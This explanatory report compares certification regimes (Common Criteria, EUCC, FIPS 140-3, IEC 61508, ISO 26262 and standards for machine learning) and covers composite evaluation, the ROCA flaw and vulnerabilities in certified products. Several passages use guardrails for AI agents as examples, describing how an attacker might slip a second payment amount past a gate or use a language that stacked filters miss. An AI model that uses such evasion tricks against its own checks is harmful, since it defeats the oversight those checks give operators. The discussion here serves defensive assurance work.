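The American scheme has dropped EALs and relies on exact conformance and prescribed tests instead. The Palo Alto Networks firewall therefore has no EAL, although several of its assurance requirements are the same as those of EAL1.

ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022) calls the American model "specification-based" and the graded model "attack-based". In the first, evaluators work through a list that everyone knows in advance, while in the second they design tests for the particular product and adapt them to what they find.

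The main argument for prescribed tests is consistency. Vendors can prepare for them, and a lenient laboratory has less room to skip difficult work. Buyers can be fairly confident that two firewalls with the same profile and selections went through the same tests. With EALs, two laboratories may choose different tests for similar products.

A fixed list, however, omits attacks that its authors did not think of. ISO/IEC accepts this limitation. Evaluators using the attack-based approach can try a technique published last month, or look for mistakes typical of the programming language the vendor used. From EAL4 upwards, they can also consult the source code. They can evaluate a new type of product, such as a guardrail for AI agents, before anyone has written a profile for it.

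In practice, the two approaches overlap. ISO/IEC describes specification-based evaluators as working only from a predefined list, but the laboratory that tested the Palo Alto Networks firewall also formed its own hypotheses about likely flaws. Evaluators using the graded model can also use detailed test methods where a technology is mature. It seems sensible to prescribe tests for behaviour that people can specify exactly, and to add a deeper, open-ended search where a capable attacker is likely.

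The European Union's scheme, the EUCC, keeps the attack-based approach but grades certificates by the level of vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN). The European Commission's 2024 implementing regulation requires AVA_VAN.1 or 2 for a "substantial" certificate and AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5 for a "high" one. Without any additions, EAL2 and EAL3 therefore both correspond to "substantial", and EAL4 to "high".

A vendor can't reach the higher level with better paperwork alone, because evaluators also have to assume a stronger attacker. But a product can earn the EUCC's "high" label with AVA_VAN.3 even if an attack worth 14 points succeeds against it, so the label doesn't guarantee resistance to attackers with high attack potential. At AVA_VAN.5, a product fails if any attack below 25 points succeeds. Buyers who expect well-funded attackers should check the AVA_VAN number and which functions it applies to.

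## How do other fields certify a single part or safety function?

Partial certificates are also widely used outside the Common Criteria. The American standard FIPS 140-3 covers the part of a product that performs its cryptography. The international standard IEC 61508 covers safety functions, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. In the car industry, ISO 26262 lets a supplier develop a component before knowing which car it will go into.

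### Cryptographic modules

A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware that does a product's cryptography within a defined boundary. It could be a chip in a payment terminal or a software library that a messaging app calls. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run the programme that validates these modules. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), American federal agencies that need cryptography must use validated modules and treat data encrypted by anything else as unprotected.

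FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which sorts them into eleven areas, including interfaces, user authentication, physical security, key management and self-tests. A companion standard breaks each requirement into a statement that must be true of the module, the evidence the vendor must supply, and the steps the tester must carry out. An accredited laboratory tests the module, and the programme reviews the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate.

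The standard has four security levels. SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a vendor's guide, describes Level 1 as suitable for basic software and Level 4 as a fully hardened module that withstands environmental attacks, such as extreme temperatures. Broadly, a Level 2 module must show when someone has physically tampered with it, and a Level 3 module must also respond, for example by erasing its keys. A module in a guarded building may need less physical protection than one in a public place.

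These levels grade both the protections and the evidence for them, as the Orange Book did, whereas EALs grade only the evidence. A single scale probably works better for cryptographic modules than it did for computer systems in general, because the modules all do similar work.

Algorithm validation is a separate step. The tester gives the vendor's implementation inputs, such as a key and a message, and checks its outputs against the known correct ones. This catches programming errors, but an algorithm can produce correct results inside a module that lets anyone read the key. Module validation is supposed to catch that problem.

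Neither step covers the application that calls the module. A messaging app could encrypt every message with a validated module and also save an unencrypted copy in a log. NIST warns that the validation provides no assurance that a product uses its embedded module correctly. The vendor may advertise "FIPS 140-3 Inside", but may not claim that the product itself is validated. A vendor that calls its product "compliant" is saying only that it believes the product meets the requirements.

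NIST advises buyers to ask for a signed letter confirming that the validated module provides all the cryptographic services in the product, and to compare the module's version with the public list. The letter helps rule out a product that bypasses its validated module, but it would not reveal the unencrypted log.

### From a hazard to a safety integrity level

IEC 61508 applies to safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. Engineers specify each function against a particular hazard. For a gas pipeline that could burst, the function might be "When the pressure exceeds 100 bar, close the inlet valve within two seconds." The function includes everything needed to do this, from the pressure sensor to the valve.

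Engineers then work out how reliable the function must be. Suppose the pressure would exceed the limit once every ten years, and the operator can tolerate a burst once every 5,000 years. The function must reduce the risk by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most one in 500 of the times it is needed. The standard groups such targets into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The table combines the bands given in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by an industry group, and by Intertek (2026), a certification company.

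| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The pipeline function therefore needs SIL 2. Engineers use the probability of failure on demand for functions needed no more than about once a year, and the hourly rate in the last column for functions that operate frequently or continuously.

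A SIL is tied more closely to the danger than an EAL is. Common Criteria evaluators take the vendor's list of threats as given, whereas IEC 61508 requires hazard and risk analysis. A mistake in that analysis still affects the result. If the pressure actually exceeds the limit every year, a function that exactly meets its SIL 2 target will allow ten times as many bursts as the operator intended.

### A worked calculation

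Suppose the inlet valve can stick open without anyone noticing, which engineers call a dangerous undetected failure. Assume this happens at a rate of one in a million (10⁻⁶) per hour, and that staff run a proof test once a year, closing the valve on purpose and repairing it if it sticks.

Immediately after a test, the probability that the valve is stuck is close to zero. It then rises almost in a straight line for 8,760 hours, to about 0.0088 just before the next test. The average is half of that:

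average probability of failure on demand ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

= 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0044 (4.4 × 10⁻³)

The valve would fail on about one demand in 228, within the SIL 2 band for random hardware failures. *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, uses the same formula and assumes that repairs take little time compared with the interval between tests.

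The result depends on the plant's maintenance as much as on the valve. If staff test the same valve every three years, the average rises to 0.013, which is only in the SIL 1 band.

The formula also assumes that the test finds every dangerous failure. The 61508 Association gives an example of a valve test that includes no leak test and therefore finds only about 85% of failures. The rest stay hidden until somebody restores the valve to as-new condition. If the plant in the worked example used a test with 85% coverage and renewed its valve every ten years, the calculation would be:

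0.85 × 0.0044 + 0.15 × 0.044 ≈ 0.010

To more decimal places the result is 0.0103, so the valve narrowly misses SIL 2 even with yearly tests.

More frequent testing does not reduce the risk from failures that the test cannot detect. In an illustrative example from HSE, a plant fully tests a valve every four years, which gives an average probability of failure of 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months reduces this to 0.015. But even hourly partial tests could not bring it below 0.014, because the failures they miss stay hidden until the next full test.

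### A component has no SIL of its own

The calculation so far covers only a valve, but a SIL applies to the whole safety function. The 61508 Association gives a worked example of a complete function with three pressure sensors, a controller and two valve assemblies. The function's average probability of failure is 0.00129, which corresponds to a risk reduction factor of 777. The valves contribute about four-fifths of that probability and the controller less than 0.2%, so a better controller would hardly make the function safer.

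In the same example, the figure depends heavily on the assumptions used. When the 61508 Association allows for imperfect proof tests and makes more cautious assumptions about failures that affect several parts at once, the risk reduction factor falls from 777 to 295. Both figures are in the SIL 2 band, although the second is less than half the first.

Companies can still have individual components assessed. An assessment of modules from Pepperl+Fuchs, an industrial equipment maker, limits each one to 10% of the failure probability that SIL 2 allows, because it is only one part of a safety function. This makes the limit 0.001, and one version achieves about 0.0001 with yearly tests. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the British standards body's page on the draft third edition of IEC 61508, confirms that the standard can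 be applied to part of a safety function but does not give that part a final SIL. Phrases like "a SIL 2 valve" are therefore misleading unless they mean the valve is suitable for a SIL 2 function.

### Why software gets no such number

According to ABB, which supplies industrial control systems, a SIL requires a suitable failure probability, a suitable hardware architecture, and sufficient systematic capability in each device. The architecture's suitability depends partly on how many faults the hardware can tolerate.

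Systematic capability concerns failures caused by mistakes in specification, design or programming. Unlike the valve, software does not wear out. If a controller misreads every pressure above 999 bar as zero, every copy has that fault from the first day but works correctly until such a reading arrives. Running a hundred copies on the same inputs would reveal no more than running one. How often the software fails depends on its inputs, which may differ from plant to plant.

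Under IEC 61508, assessors therefore judge software by how it was developed. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*, developers must use techniques that avoid faults or control their effects, and the required techniques depend on the systematic capability the software needs. Typical techniques are coding rules, design reviews and automated analysis of the source code.

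This evidence is indirect, because a careful team can still write a faulty program. An EAL is indirect evidence for the same reason. People seem to confuse systematic capability with the SIL. Genorma's standards-tracker entry, *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, lists a clearer distinction between the two among the third edition's main changes. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026, and Genorma still lists it as in development.

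### Safety manuals and assumed requirements

The maker of a certified component cannot control how customers use it, so the maker supplies a safety manual that states the conditions of use. For a certified pressure sensor, the manual usually explains how to do the proof test and what share of dangerous failures the test can find. The 61508 Association cautions that the integrator, the company that builds the complete safety system, must consider whether these figures suit its application. IEC 61508 also requires software developers to give validation information to the integrator, and operation and maintenance information to the user.

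A safety manual has much the same role as the assumptions about the operational environment in a security target, but the effect of ignoring it can be easier to calculate. If the manual assumes yearly tests and a plant tests every three years, an engineer can work out how much protection the plant has lost, whereas nobody can do a similar calculation for a firewall whose administrators are dishonest.

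ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, goes further in letting suppliers work from assumptions. A chip maker that wants to sell the same processor to many carmakers cannot wait for each of them to specify its safety requirements, so it can develop the processor as a "safety element out of context". It assumes what a typical car would require of the processor and how the rest of the car will behave, documents these assumptions, and develops the processor based on them.

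For example, the chip maker might assume that the power steering switches to a safe state within 50 milliseconds of the processor reporting a fault. A carmaker that wants to use the processor must check whether its own design does this. If its steering takes 100 milliseconds, the carmaker has to show that the delay is harmless, or one of the two companies may have to change its product. Until the carmaker has checked the assumptions, the evidence supports only a conditional claim about the processor.

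The vendor of a guardrail for AI agents is in a similar position. It doesn't know which tools its customers will connect to their agents, so it has to leave the customers to check its assumptions.

### How safety standards treat machine learning

Judging software by its development process works best when engineers first specify what the software should do, then write code to do it. Much of a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from training data, and reviewers cannot trace each decision to a line in the specification.

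A technical report from 2024, ISO/IEC TR 5469, was the first step towards dealing with this in general functional safety. It offers guidance, and Nemko Digital, a certification company, stresses that it contains no mandatory requirements. As iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) summarises it, the report covers three uses of AI:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a camera system that detects people near a machine
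- conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment controlled by AI
- AI tools that help engineers to develop safety functions.

A policy gate around an AI agent is most like a conventional safety function around AI-controlled equipment, so engineers can assess it mostly with existing methods.

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Roughly, engineers can develop and review class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and engineers can identify ones that would reduce the risk enough. For class III, nobody has yet identified adequate methods.

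The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes. According to BSI, it applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms together with extra requirements from the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. For class III, BSI mentions only that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware running the algorithm. A chip could therefore be suitable for a SIL 2 function while running a neural network to which no SIL applies.

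The extra requirements do not appear to be ready. *Artificial intelligence*, a page from the German standards body DIN, lists part 1 of TS 22440, which contains the requirements, as a project. *ISO/IEC CD TS 22440-3*, from the Serbian standards body ISS, shows that part 3, on examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026. ISO and IEC do not appear to have published any part of the series since then. If the new edition of IEC 61508 comes out before TS 22440, which it relies on, developers of class II systems may have to wait for TS 22440.

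Carmakers already have a more specific document, ISO/PAS 8800. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains how it works with two other standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a broken camera or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where a system works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as a camera that cannot recognise pedestrians in fog. ISO/PAS 8800 adds safety requirements for the AI system itself, with repeated feedback between AI development and the safety plan for the rest of the vehicle.

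*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers derive those requirements. They start from what the AI has to do, the safety requirements it inherits from the vehicle and the range of inputs it may meet, then add what they learn from safety analyses and from weaknesses discovered after the vehicle goes into use. This procedure addresses whether the specification is adequate for the danger, which developers cannot establish by testing whether the AI meets the specification.

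Another approach is to leave the AI uncertified and certify a conventional monitor around it. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that detects failures of an AI component and switches the system to a safe state. The paper argues that this offers a clear path to certification under ISO 26262, even if the AI fails without warning. The argument is plausible where engineers can define failure precisely and the system has a safe state. A factory robot can usually stop safely, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway may not be able to. The monitor also provides no protection against failures its designers did not anticipate.

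### Failure by chance and failure by an adversary's choice

Safety calculations treat dangerous failures as accidents. The figure of 0.0044 is valid only if the valve is no more likely to be stuck when the plant needs it than at any other time. That is a reasonable assumption for corrosion or a worn seal, but an attacker can disable the valve first and then raise the pressure. The average over a year doesn't predict how often such an attack will succeed.

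Software faults become more serious for the same reason. A controller that mishandles one rare input may run safely for decades if the input arises only by accident. An attacker who knows about the fault and can supply the input can make the controller fail every time.

Redundancy also loses much of its value. Suppose a plant installs two of the valves from the worked example, and either can shut off the gas. If their failures are independent, the average probability that both are stuck is about 0.00003. If 10% of failures affect both valves at once, it is about 0.0005, roughly a tenth of the probability for one valve. But if the same software flaw lets an attacker hold both valves open, the second valve adds no protection against that attack.

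IEC 61508 largely leaves this problem to other standards. According to BSI's page on the draft, engineers must consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but the draft refers them to security standards such as the IEC 62443 series for the protective measures.

Security schemes have the opposite limitation. Common Criteria evaluators score the effort an attack takes but do not try to predict how often anyone will attempt it. The firewall's certificate also includes no estimate of how often its hardware will break down. FIPS 140-3 covers some accidental faults through its self-tests, but its four levels are "qualitative" and do not correspond to failure rates.

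A guardrail for an AI agent has to handle both kinds of failure. A payment gate might crash under heavy load and let a payment through, or an attacker might word a request so that the gate misreads the amount. Reliability figures from ordinary use would help a buyer judge the risk of a crash, but not the risk of an attack, because an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

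## Does a system built from certified parts inherit their assurance?

A system does not automatically inherit the assurance of its parts. A part's certificate is conditional, meaning that the part provides guarantee G if assumption A holds. The system gains G only once someone has shown that A holds there. Otherwise, secure parts can still make an insecure system, according to *Trustworthy MILS* (2015), a report by the European research project EURO-MILS on evaluating aircraft and car software.

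### Matching assumptions with guarantees

Suppose an AI agent sends payment requests through a gate to a payment service, and both the gate and the service hold certificates.

- The gate guarantees that no request above 500 euros gets through without a person's approval. It assumes that each request states only one amount.
- The payment service guarantees that it pays the amount in the request, and if a request states two amounts, it uses the last one. It assumes that something upstream has already checked the amount.

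The agent then sends a request that states 400 euros and, further down, 40,000 euros. The gate reads 400 and lets the request through, and the service pays 40,000. Both products work as their certificates describe, but the system fails because nobody made sure that a request can state only one amount.

The company that connects the two products could fix this by making the service reject any request with two amounts, so that the service guarantees what the gate assumes. But someone has to notice the mismatch first, and a laboratory that examines only one of the products has little reason to look for it.

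Two parts can also each depend on the other's guarantee. A login program may guarantee that only administrators get administrator rights, as long as nobody has altered its password file. The operating system may guarantee that only administrators can alter that file, as long as the login program works. Both guarantees hold if the system starts in a secure state and neither part has a flaw, but a flaw in either part can break both.

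ECSO's *European Cyber Security Certification* (2020), a guide from a European industry association, calls the result of such matching a "statement of compatibility". The statement sets out the conditions under which a product can rely on a certified part without the part being evaluated again.

The matching is harder for some arrangements of parts than for others. The Common Criteria distinguishes three. In a layered product, one part runs on top of another, as an application runs on an operating system. In a networked product, the parts communicate over a channel. In an embedded product, one part, such as a software library, sits inside another, usually with nothing separating them. The standard provides special evaluation procedures only for layered products. The payment gate and the payment service are networked, so evaluators would probably have to examine them together as one target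 of evaluation or work out their own method.

Even in a layered product, the lower layer's certificate may not cover a function that the upper layer needs. *Regulative Baseline* (2017), a report from another European research project, certMILS, gives the example of a database that relies on the operating system to lock files. If the operating system's evaluators did not examine file locking, its certificate provides no evidence that the locking works.

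### Composite evaluation of smart cards

Smart cards, such as bank cards and identity cards, consist of a chip with software on top, often from different companies. One chip may end up in dozens of products, so it would be wasteful to evaluate it again for each one. Composite evaluation avoids this:

1. A laboratory evaluates the chip, and a certification body certifies it.
2. The laboratory writes a shortened technical report for whoever will evaluate the finished card, because the full report usually contains trade secrets. The short version describes the attacks it tried, in enough detail for others to repeat them, and points out weaknesses that the card's software has to compensate for.
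3. The software developer follows the chip's user guidance, which may require the software to configure or switch on some of the chip's protections.
4. With the chip maker's permission, the laboratory evaluating the card receives the short report. It checks that the software follows the guidance and that the right versions went into the card, then tests and attacks the finished card.

The resulting certificate covers the chip and its software together, and it can reach any assurance level, including those that require resistance to attackers with high attack potential. The Common Criteria also forbids the software from relying on chip functions outside the chip's own target of evaluation, which rules out the file-locking problem.

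Two European documents add detail to this procedure. A group of European certification authorities provides a template for the short report (SOG-IS, 2018). ENISA's *Composite product evaluation and certification for CC:2022* (2025) addresses points that the standard leaves wholly or partly open.

Evaluation results become outdated, so the body that certifies the card needs an up-to-date report on the chip. It may also ask for new test attacks on the chip before accepting the old results.

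### Combining two certified parts

Composite evaluation starts with one certified part. The Common Criteria's composition class, ACO, is for cases where both parts already have certificates, and evaluators examine only how the parts interact. Common Criteria (2022) defines three composed assurance packages (CAPs) for this purpose:

| Package | What evaluators examine | Attacker the system must resist |
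|---|---|---|
| CAP-A | Description of the interfaces between the parts, tests of those interfaces, review for vulnerabilities | No level stated |
| CAP-B | Also the design of the main subsystems, with more complete tests | Basic |
| CAP-C | Also the design of individual modules | Enhanced-basic |

The scale stops at enhanced-basic because evaluators get only limited information about how the parts work internally. Two parts that each resist attackers with high attack potential can therefore reach no higher than CAP-C when combined, which EURO-MILS considers roughly equivalent to EAL4.

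The work also multiplies with the number of parts, because each interacting pair needs its own assessment. Three applications that each run on two platforms would need six assessments.

Few vendors use this route, which certMILS said in 2017 "has hardly found application". It adds little at low assurance levels and cannot reach high ones, partly because developers are reluctant to share their designs. The Common Criteria, by contrast, describes composite evaluation as already widely used.

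Furgel, Saftig and colleagues, in *Non-Interfering Composed Evaluation*, propose a way to lift the limit on a combined system's assurance. Each part's evaluators would list everything the part needs from its surroundings to remain secure. The system's evaluators would then match every item to a functional requirement or an instruction in the other part's documents. If everything matched, they would not need to search for vulnerabilities again, and a vendor could replace one part cheaply. If two parts relied on contradictory assumptions, for example about timing, nobody could certify the combination.

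The proposal turns the logic of assumptions and guarantees into a procedure, but it depends on complete lists of both. For example, the payment gate's evaluators might not have thought to write down that a request should state only one amount.

### How often vendors reuse certified parts

Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, measured reuse by searching the public documents of 5,394 certified products for the identifiers of other certificates. They found 2,712 references. Some only point to an older version of the same product, so the researchers trained a classifier to separate these from references to a reused part. The classifier was right about 90% of the time, so the resulting counts are good estimates.

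About 62% of smart cards and their chips reused part of another certified product or its evaluation. The share was 12% for related devices, such as products for digital signatures, and under 3% for everything else. Smart cards suit such reuse unusually well because they have clear layers and a few chip makers supply many card makers.

### ROCA and the Estonian identity card

RSA is a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures. Its public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and an attacker who finds those primes can work out the private key. Infineon, a German chip maker, supplied a library that generated RSA keys on its chips. The library chose primes with so much hidden structure that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public key alone. The researchers who found the flaw named it ROCA.

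Infineon's chips held Common Criteria certificates that covered the library, and card makers relied on those certificates when they certified their own products. They assumed the chip would generate strong keys, which matched a certified guarantee, but the guarantee was false. Any card that used the library to generate its RSA keys inherited the flaw, even if evaluators had carefully checked that the parts fitted together.

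The next problem was finding those cards. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) reconstructed in *sec-certs* what the authorities could have learned at the time. On 20 June 2017, an affected Austrian e-health provider sent an incident report to all EU member states. It mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library that affected RSA keys. It named two CardOS products and the company that had integrated them, but not Infineon.

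The report did not alert the Estonian government that its national identity cards were at risk. The government learned of the flaw only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which citizens could vote online with the cards.

The researchers then tried to find the Estonian card by following references between certificates, starting from the two CardOS products. The CardOS certificates led to two certificates for versions of an Infineon chip, the M7892. More than a hundred other certificates referred to those two, but the Estonian card's did not, because the card used a different Infineon chip with the same RSA library.

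To find the Estonian card, the researchers had to start from every chip that contained version 1.02.013 of the library. The certificates for the M7892 listed the library only as an optional part of the chip, so someone following the chip's identifiers could easily miss what the products had in common. An expert had to connect the report's brief mention of a library with the right starting point.

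Publishing the flaw did not make it much easier to trace the affected products. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the exact version of the library, but at first mentioned only the security chips used in computers, not smart cards. A search for the version number on the official Common Criteria website returned 32 certificates. The researchers' software linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that referred to those. Some of the 119 products may not have been vulnerable, since a product can refer to a chip without using its RSA library, but the list gave investigators a much better starting point.

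### A few chips under many products

ROCA spread widely because many products depend on a few chips. In a 2024 study, Janovsky and colleagues counted the products that relied on each certified part, directly or through other parts. An Infineon chip with the ROCA library had the most, with 77 products relying on it. By November 2023, the ten most relied-on parts, all of them chips, affected 23% of smart cards with valid certificates.

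The researchers also checked by hand whether the products contained the parts they referred to. In the groups of linked products they examined, about 70% of references to the most relied-on part meant the product used it as a component. They had to leave out the largest group, with 707 products, so the figure for all smart cards could be quite different.

This concentration has advantages. Evaluators can examine one shared chip more thoroughly than a hundred different ones, and parts with more dependants tend to have somewhat higher EALs. References between certificates also make it possible to trace a flaw. Certificates for most products other than smart cards contain few such references, but the products probably still share components, and a flaw in one of those would be harder to trace. For this reason, if several vendors built guardrails on the same underlying model, their certificates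 should name the model and its version.

Certificates can also outlast the evidence that supports them. The German and Dutch schemes require a new evaluation of the oldest certificate in a composite product every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found apparent violations in 1% of the Dutch products and 23% of the German ones, although some evaluations may not have been published. In June 2023, one network device received a certificate that referred to a smart card whose certificate had left the active list almost three years earlier.

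### Why layers of protection do not simply multiply

Designers often use several parts as backups for each other. Suppose a company puts two filters in front of an AI agent, and each misses 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 10% of the attacks that the first one misses, so 1% of attacks get past both.

If the filters tend to miss the same attacks, more will get through. For two filters with the same miss rate *p* and a correlation *ρ* between their errors,

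share that both miss = *p*² + *ρ* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If each filter has a miss rate of 0.1 and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both filters miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%, of attacks. The second filter catches 90% of all attacks but only 45% of those that get past the first.

This can happen even if the filters don't influence each other. Suppose there are 2,200 attacks, and 400 of them are in a language that neither filter handles well. Each filter misses 55% of those 400 at random and catches everything else, so each misses 220 attacks, or 10% of the total. The second filter also misses 55% of the 220 that the first one misses, so 121 attacks, or 5.5% of the total, get past both.

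An attacker who discovers the weakness will use only that language. Each filter then misses 55% of attacks, and about 30% get past both.

Safety engineers call a similar problem common-cause failure. They allow for it by estimating the share of failures that will affect all the redundant parts at once, as with the two gas valves in the earlier example.

Improving each filter separately does not solve the problem of correlated errors. If the company reduced each filter's miss rate from 10% to 1%, the share of attacks that both miss would fall from 1% to 0.01% with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, it would fall from 5.5% to about 0.5%, which is still about fifty times the share with independent errors.

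Buying the filters from different vendors may reduce the correlation, but it doesn't guarantee that. An organisation that kept CardOS cards as a backup for cards like Estonia's would have had different products on different chips, and ROCA would still have affected both. Two filters can likewise share a base model or training data without the buyer knowing. The miss rates on their separate certificates cannot show how often both filters miss the same attack. To measure that, testers have to run both filters on the same attacks, count how many get past both, and report the results separately for each type of attack.

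## What has happened to products that held such certificates?

Certified products have had vulnerabilities other than ROCA. In the 2023 study that traced the Estonian card, Janovsky and colleagues also searched for publicly known vulnerabilities in the products listed on the official Common Criteria website. They found at least one in 362 products, about 7% of those listed, and the true share is probably higher.

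### Counting known vulnerabilities

The website listed 1,631 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones. The researchers took vulnerabilities from the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists the products and versions that each flaw affects. The two sources often name the same product differently, so the researchers wrote software that matched entries only if they had the same vendor, a compatible version number and a sufficiently similar title.

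Two of the researchers checked the software's matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates and judged 89% of them correct. The software linked 88 active and 274 archived certificates to at least one vulnerability, with 3,114 vulnerabilities in total. The most common weakness was the buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data to a block of memory than the block can hold. The most common weaknesses were much the same as in open-source software, so certification does not seem to have screened out any particular kind of programming mistake.

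The 7% figure is uncertain because the software could match only 684 certificates (13%) to any product in the database. The other products may have had no reported vulnerabilities, or the software may have failed to match their names. Among the 684 matched certificates, 53% had at least one vulnerability. That is probably too high for certified products in general, since a product is more likely to be in the database if somebody has found a flaw in it.

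The researchers also counted vulnerabilities anywhere in a product, because they could not automatically identify which parts belonged to the target of evaluation. A flaw in the Palo Alto Networks firewall's URL filter would count against the firewall's certificate, even though the laboratory never examined the filter. It is therefore still unknown how often the certified functions themselves failed.

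About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after the product's certification, so evaluators could not have looked them up, although they might have discovered some themselves. The other 41% were already public. The public documents do not reveal whether the vendor had patched these in the certified version, so we cannot tell how many the laboratories missed.

### Do higher levels help?

Janovsky and colleagues then tested whether more strictly evaluated products had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities while their certificates were valid. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A negative value means that stricter evaluation tends to go with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities, and a value near zero means no such tendency.

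| Measure of strictness | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Interface description | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Procedure for fixing reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

EAL had almost no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities and a modest one (−0.28) with their severity. The researchers call correlations with severity of this size "strong", which seems generous. The square of −0.28 is 0.08, so EAL accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how products rank by severity. Mariia Bakhtina, who works on the same project, is more cautious in Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it*, saying that a higher level "helps a bit, but it's not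 a guarantee".

The modest correlation does not establish that stricter evaluation makes products safer, because vendors that seek higher levels may have been more careful to begin with. Large, popular products contain more code and attract more researchers. If they also tend to seek higher levels, this could hide a real benefit of evaluation, so the lack of a correlation with the number of vulnerabilities does not show that evaluation is useless. These figures can also mislead, as in the last row of the table, where products whose vendors had a procedure for fixing flaws had slightly more reported vulnerabilities, probably because those vendors also publish more of the flaws they learn about.

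The severity figures also come from a smaller sample, because only products with at least one known vulnerability have an average severity. Every product in the study held a certificate, so the study cannot show whether certified products are safer than uncertified ones.

The researchers left smart cards out of this analysis. They had found only 23 vulnerable smart card certificates, 16 of them affected by ROCA and seven by a flaw in a family of NXP chips. The smart card industry does not report vulnerabilities mainly through the public database, so a lack of entries there is weak evidence of security. Smart cards also tend to hold high EALs, so including them would probably have made high levels look safer than they are. However, leaving them out means the results do not cover the products that usually undergo the strictest evaluations.

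### A camera on a network without attackers

In 2018, the Norwegian scheme certified two series of network cameras from Hikvision, a Chinese manufacturer, at EAL2 with an added procedure for fixing flaws. The certificate was valid for five years, according to sec-certs' *Hikvision Network Camera Series*, the cameras' entry in the researchers' public database.

In its security target, Hikvision (2018) assumed that the cameras' network was completely isolated from the internet and all other networks, and that "Attackers have no chance to connect any malicious devices into the local network". Janovsky and colleagues infer that the laboratory probably did not test the network interface. They cite the cameras as an example of a narrow scope, not of a known break-in. They also mention anecdotal evidence that some vendors deliberately narrow the scope instead of fixing vulnerabilities.

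Hikvision's security target put the camera's encrypted management interface inside the boundary and claimed that the camera would block an address after five or seven wrong passwords, depending on the type of account. The function was therefore in scope, so the problem seems to have been the target's assumptions, which ruled out almost every threat except legitimate users trying to exceed their rights.

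Other functions did fall outside the boundary, including face detection and the detection of intruders in the picture, which Hikvision did not consider security functions. Customers also had to switch off several services, including e-mail and file transfer. The camera did not keep its video confidential on the network. A shop owner who connected the camera to the internet to watch the shop from home would have broken the main assumption, and the certificate would have provided no evidence about that use.

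### Windows in a benign environment

In October 2002, Windows 2000 received a certificate at EAL4, with an added procedure for fixing flaws. Microsoft had claimed conformance to the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which assumes that users are well managed and not hostile. The profile covers accidental or casual attempts to breach security, but not determined attacks by well-funded opponents.

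The evaluation seems to have been thorough. According to NIAP's *Validation Report Microsoft Corporation Windows 2000* (2002), the evaluators ran Microsoft's entire automated test suite on five configurations, then wrote their own tests, partly for areas that Microsoft had covered poorly. They assumed "a relatively benign environment", in which every user was authorised to see information of the same sensitivity and every machine on the network was under the same management. NIAP still expected that some users might try to bypass the controls.

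These assumptions may have suited a closed government network, but not an office computer connected to the internet. Anyone who took "EAL4" to mean that Windows was secure against hackers was misreading the certificate, although the profile made that misreading easier by describing the environment's level of risk as "moderate". Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist and prominent critic of the Common Criteria, objected to that word in *Re: Windows 2000 declared secure* (2002). He thought it needed to be read in light of a concern in the Common Criteria community that people would see assurance as impossibly difficult.

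### Keys that leaked through timing

Assumptions don't explain every case. The TPM-Fail and Minerva attacks extracted private keys from certified chips by measuring how long the chips took to sign messages.

The chips used ECDSA, a common method for digital signatures. For each signature, the chip chooses a new secret number *k* and combines it with its private key *d* and a hash *h* of the message (a short number calculated from it). The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* for a single signature can calculate the private key:

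*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) ÷ *r*

The arithmetic is modulo a large public number. In both attacks, the time the chip took revealed a little about *k*. An attacker needs to combine this information from many signatures to calculate the key.

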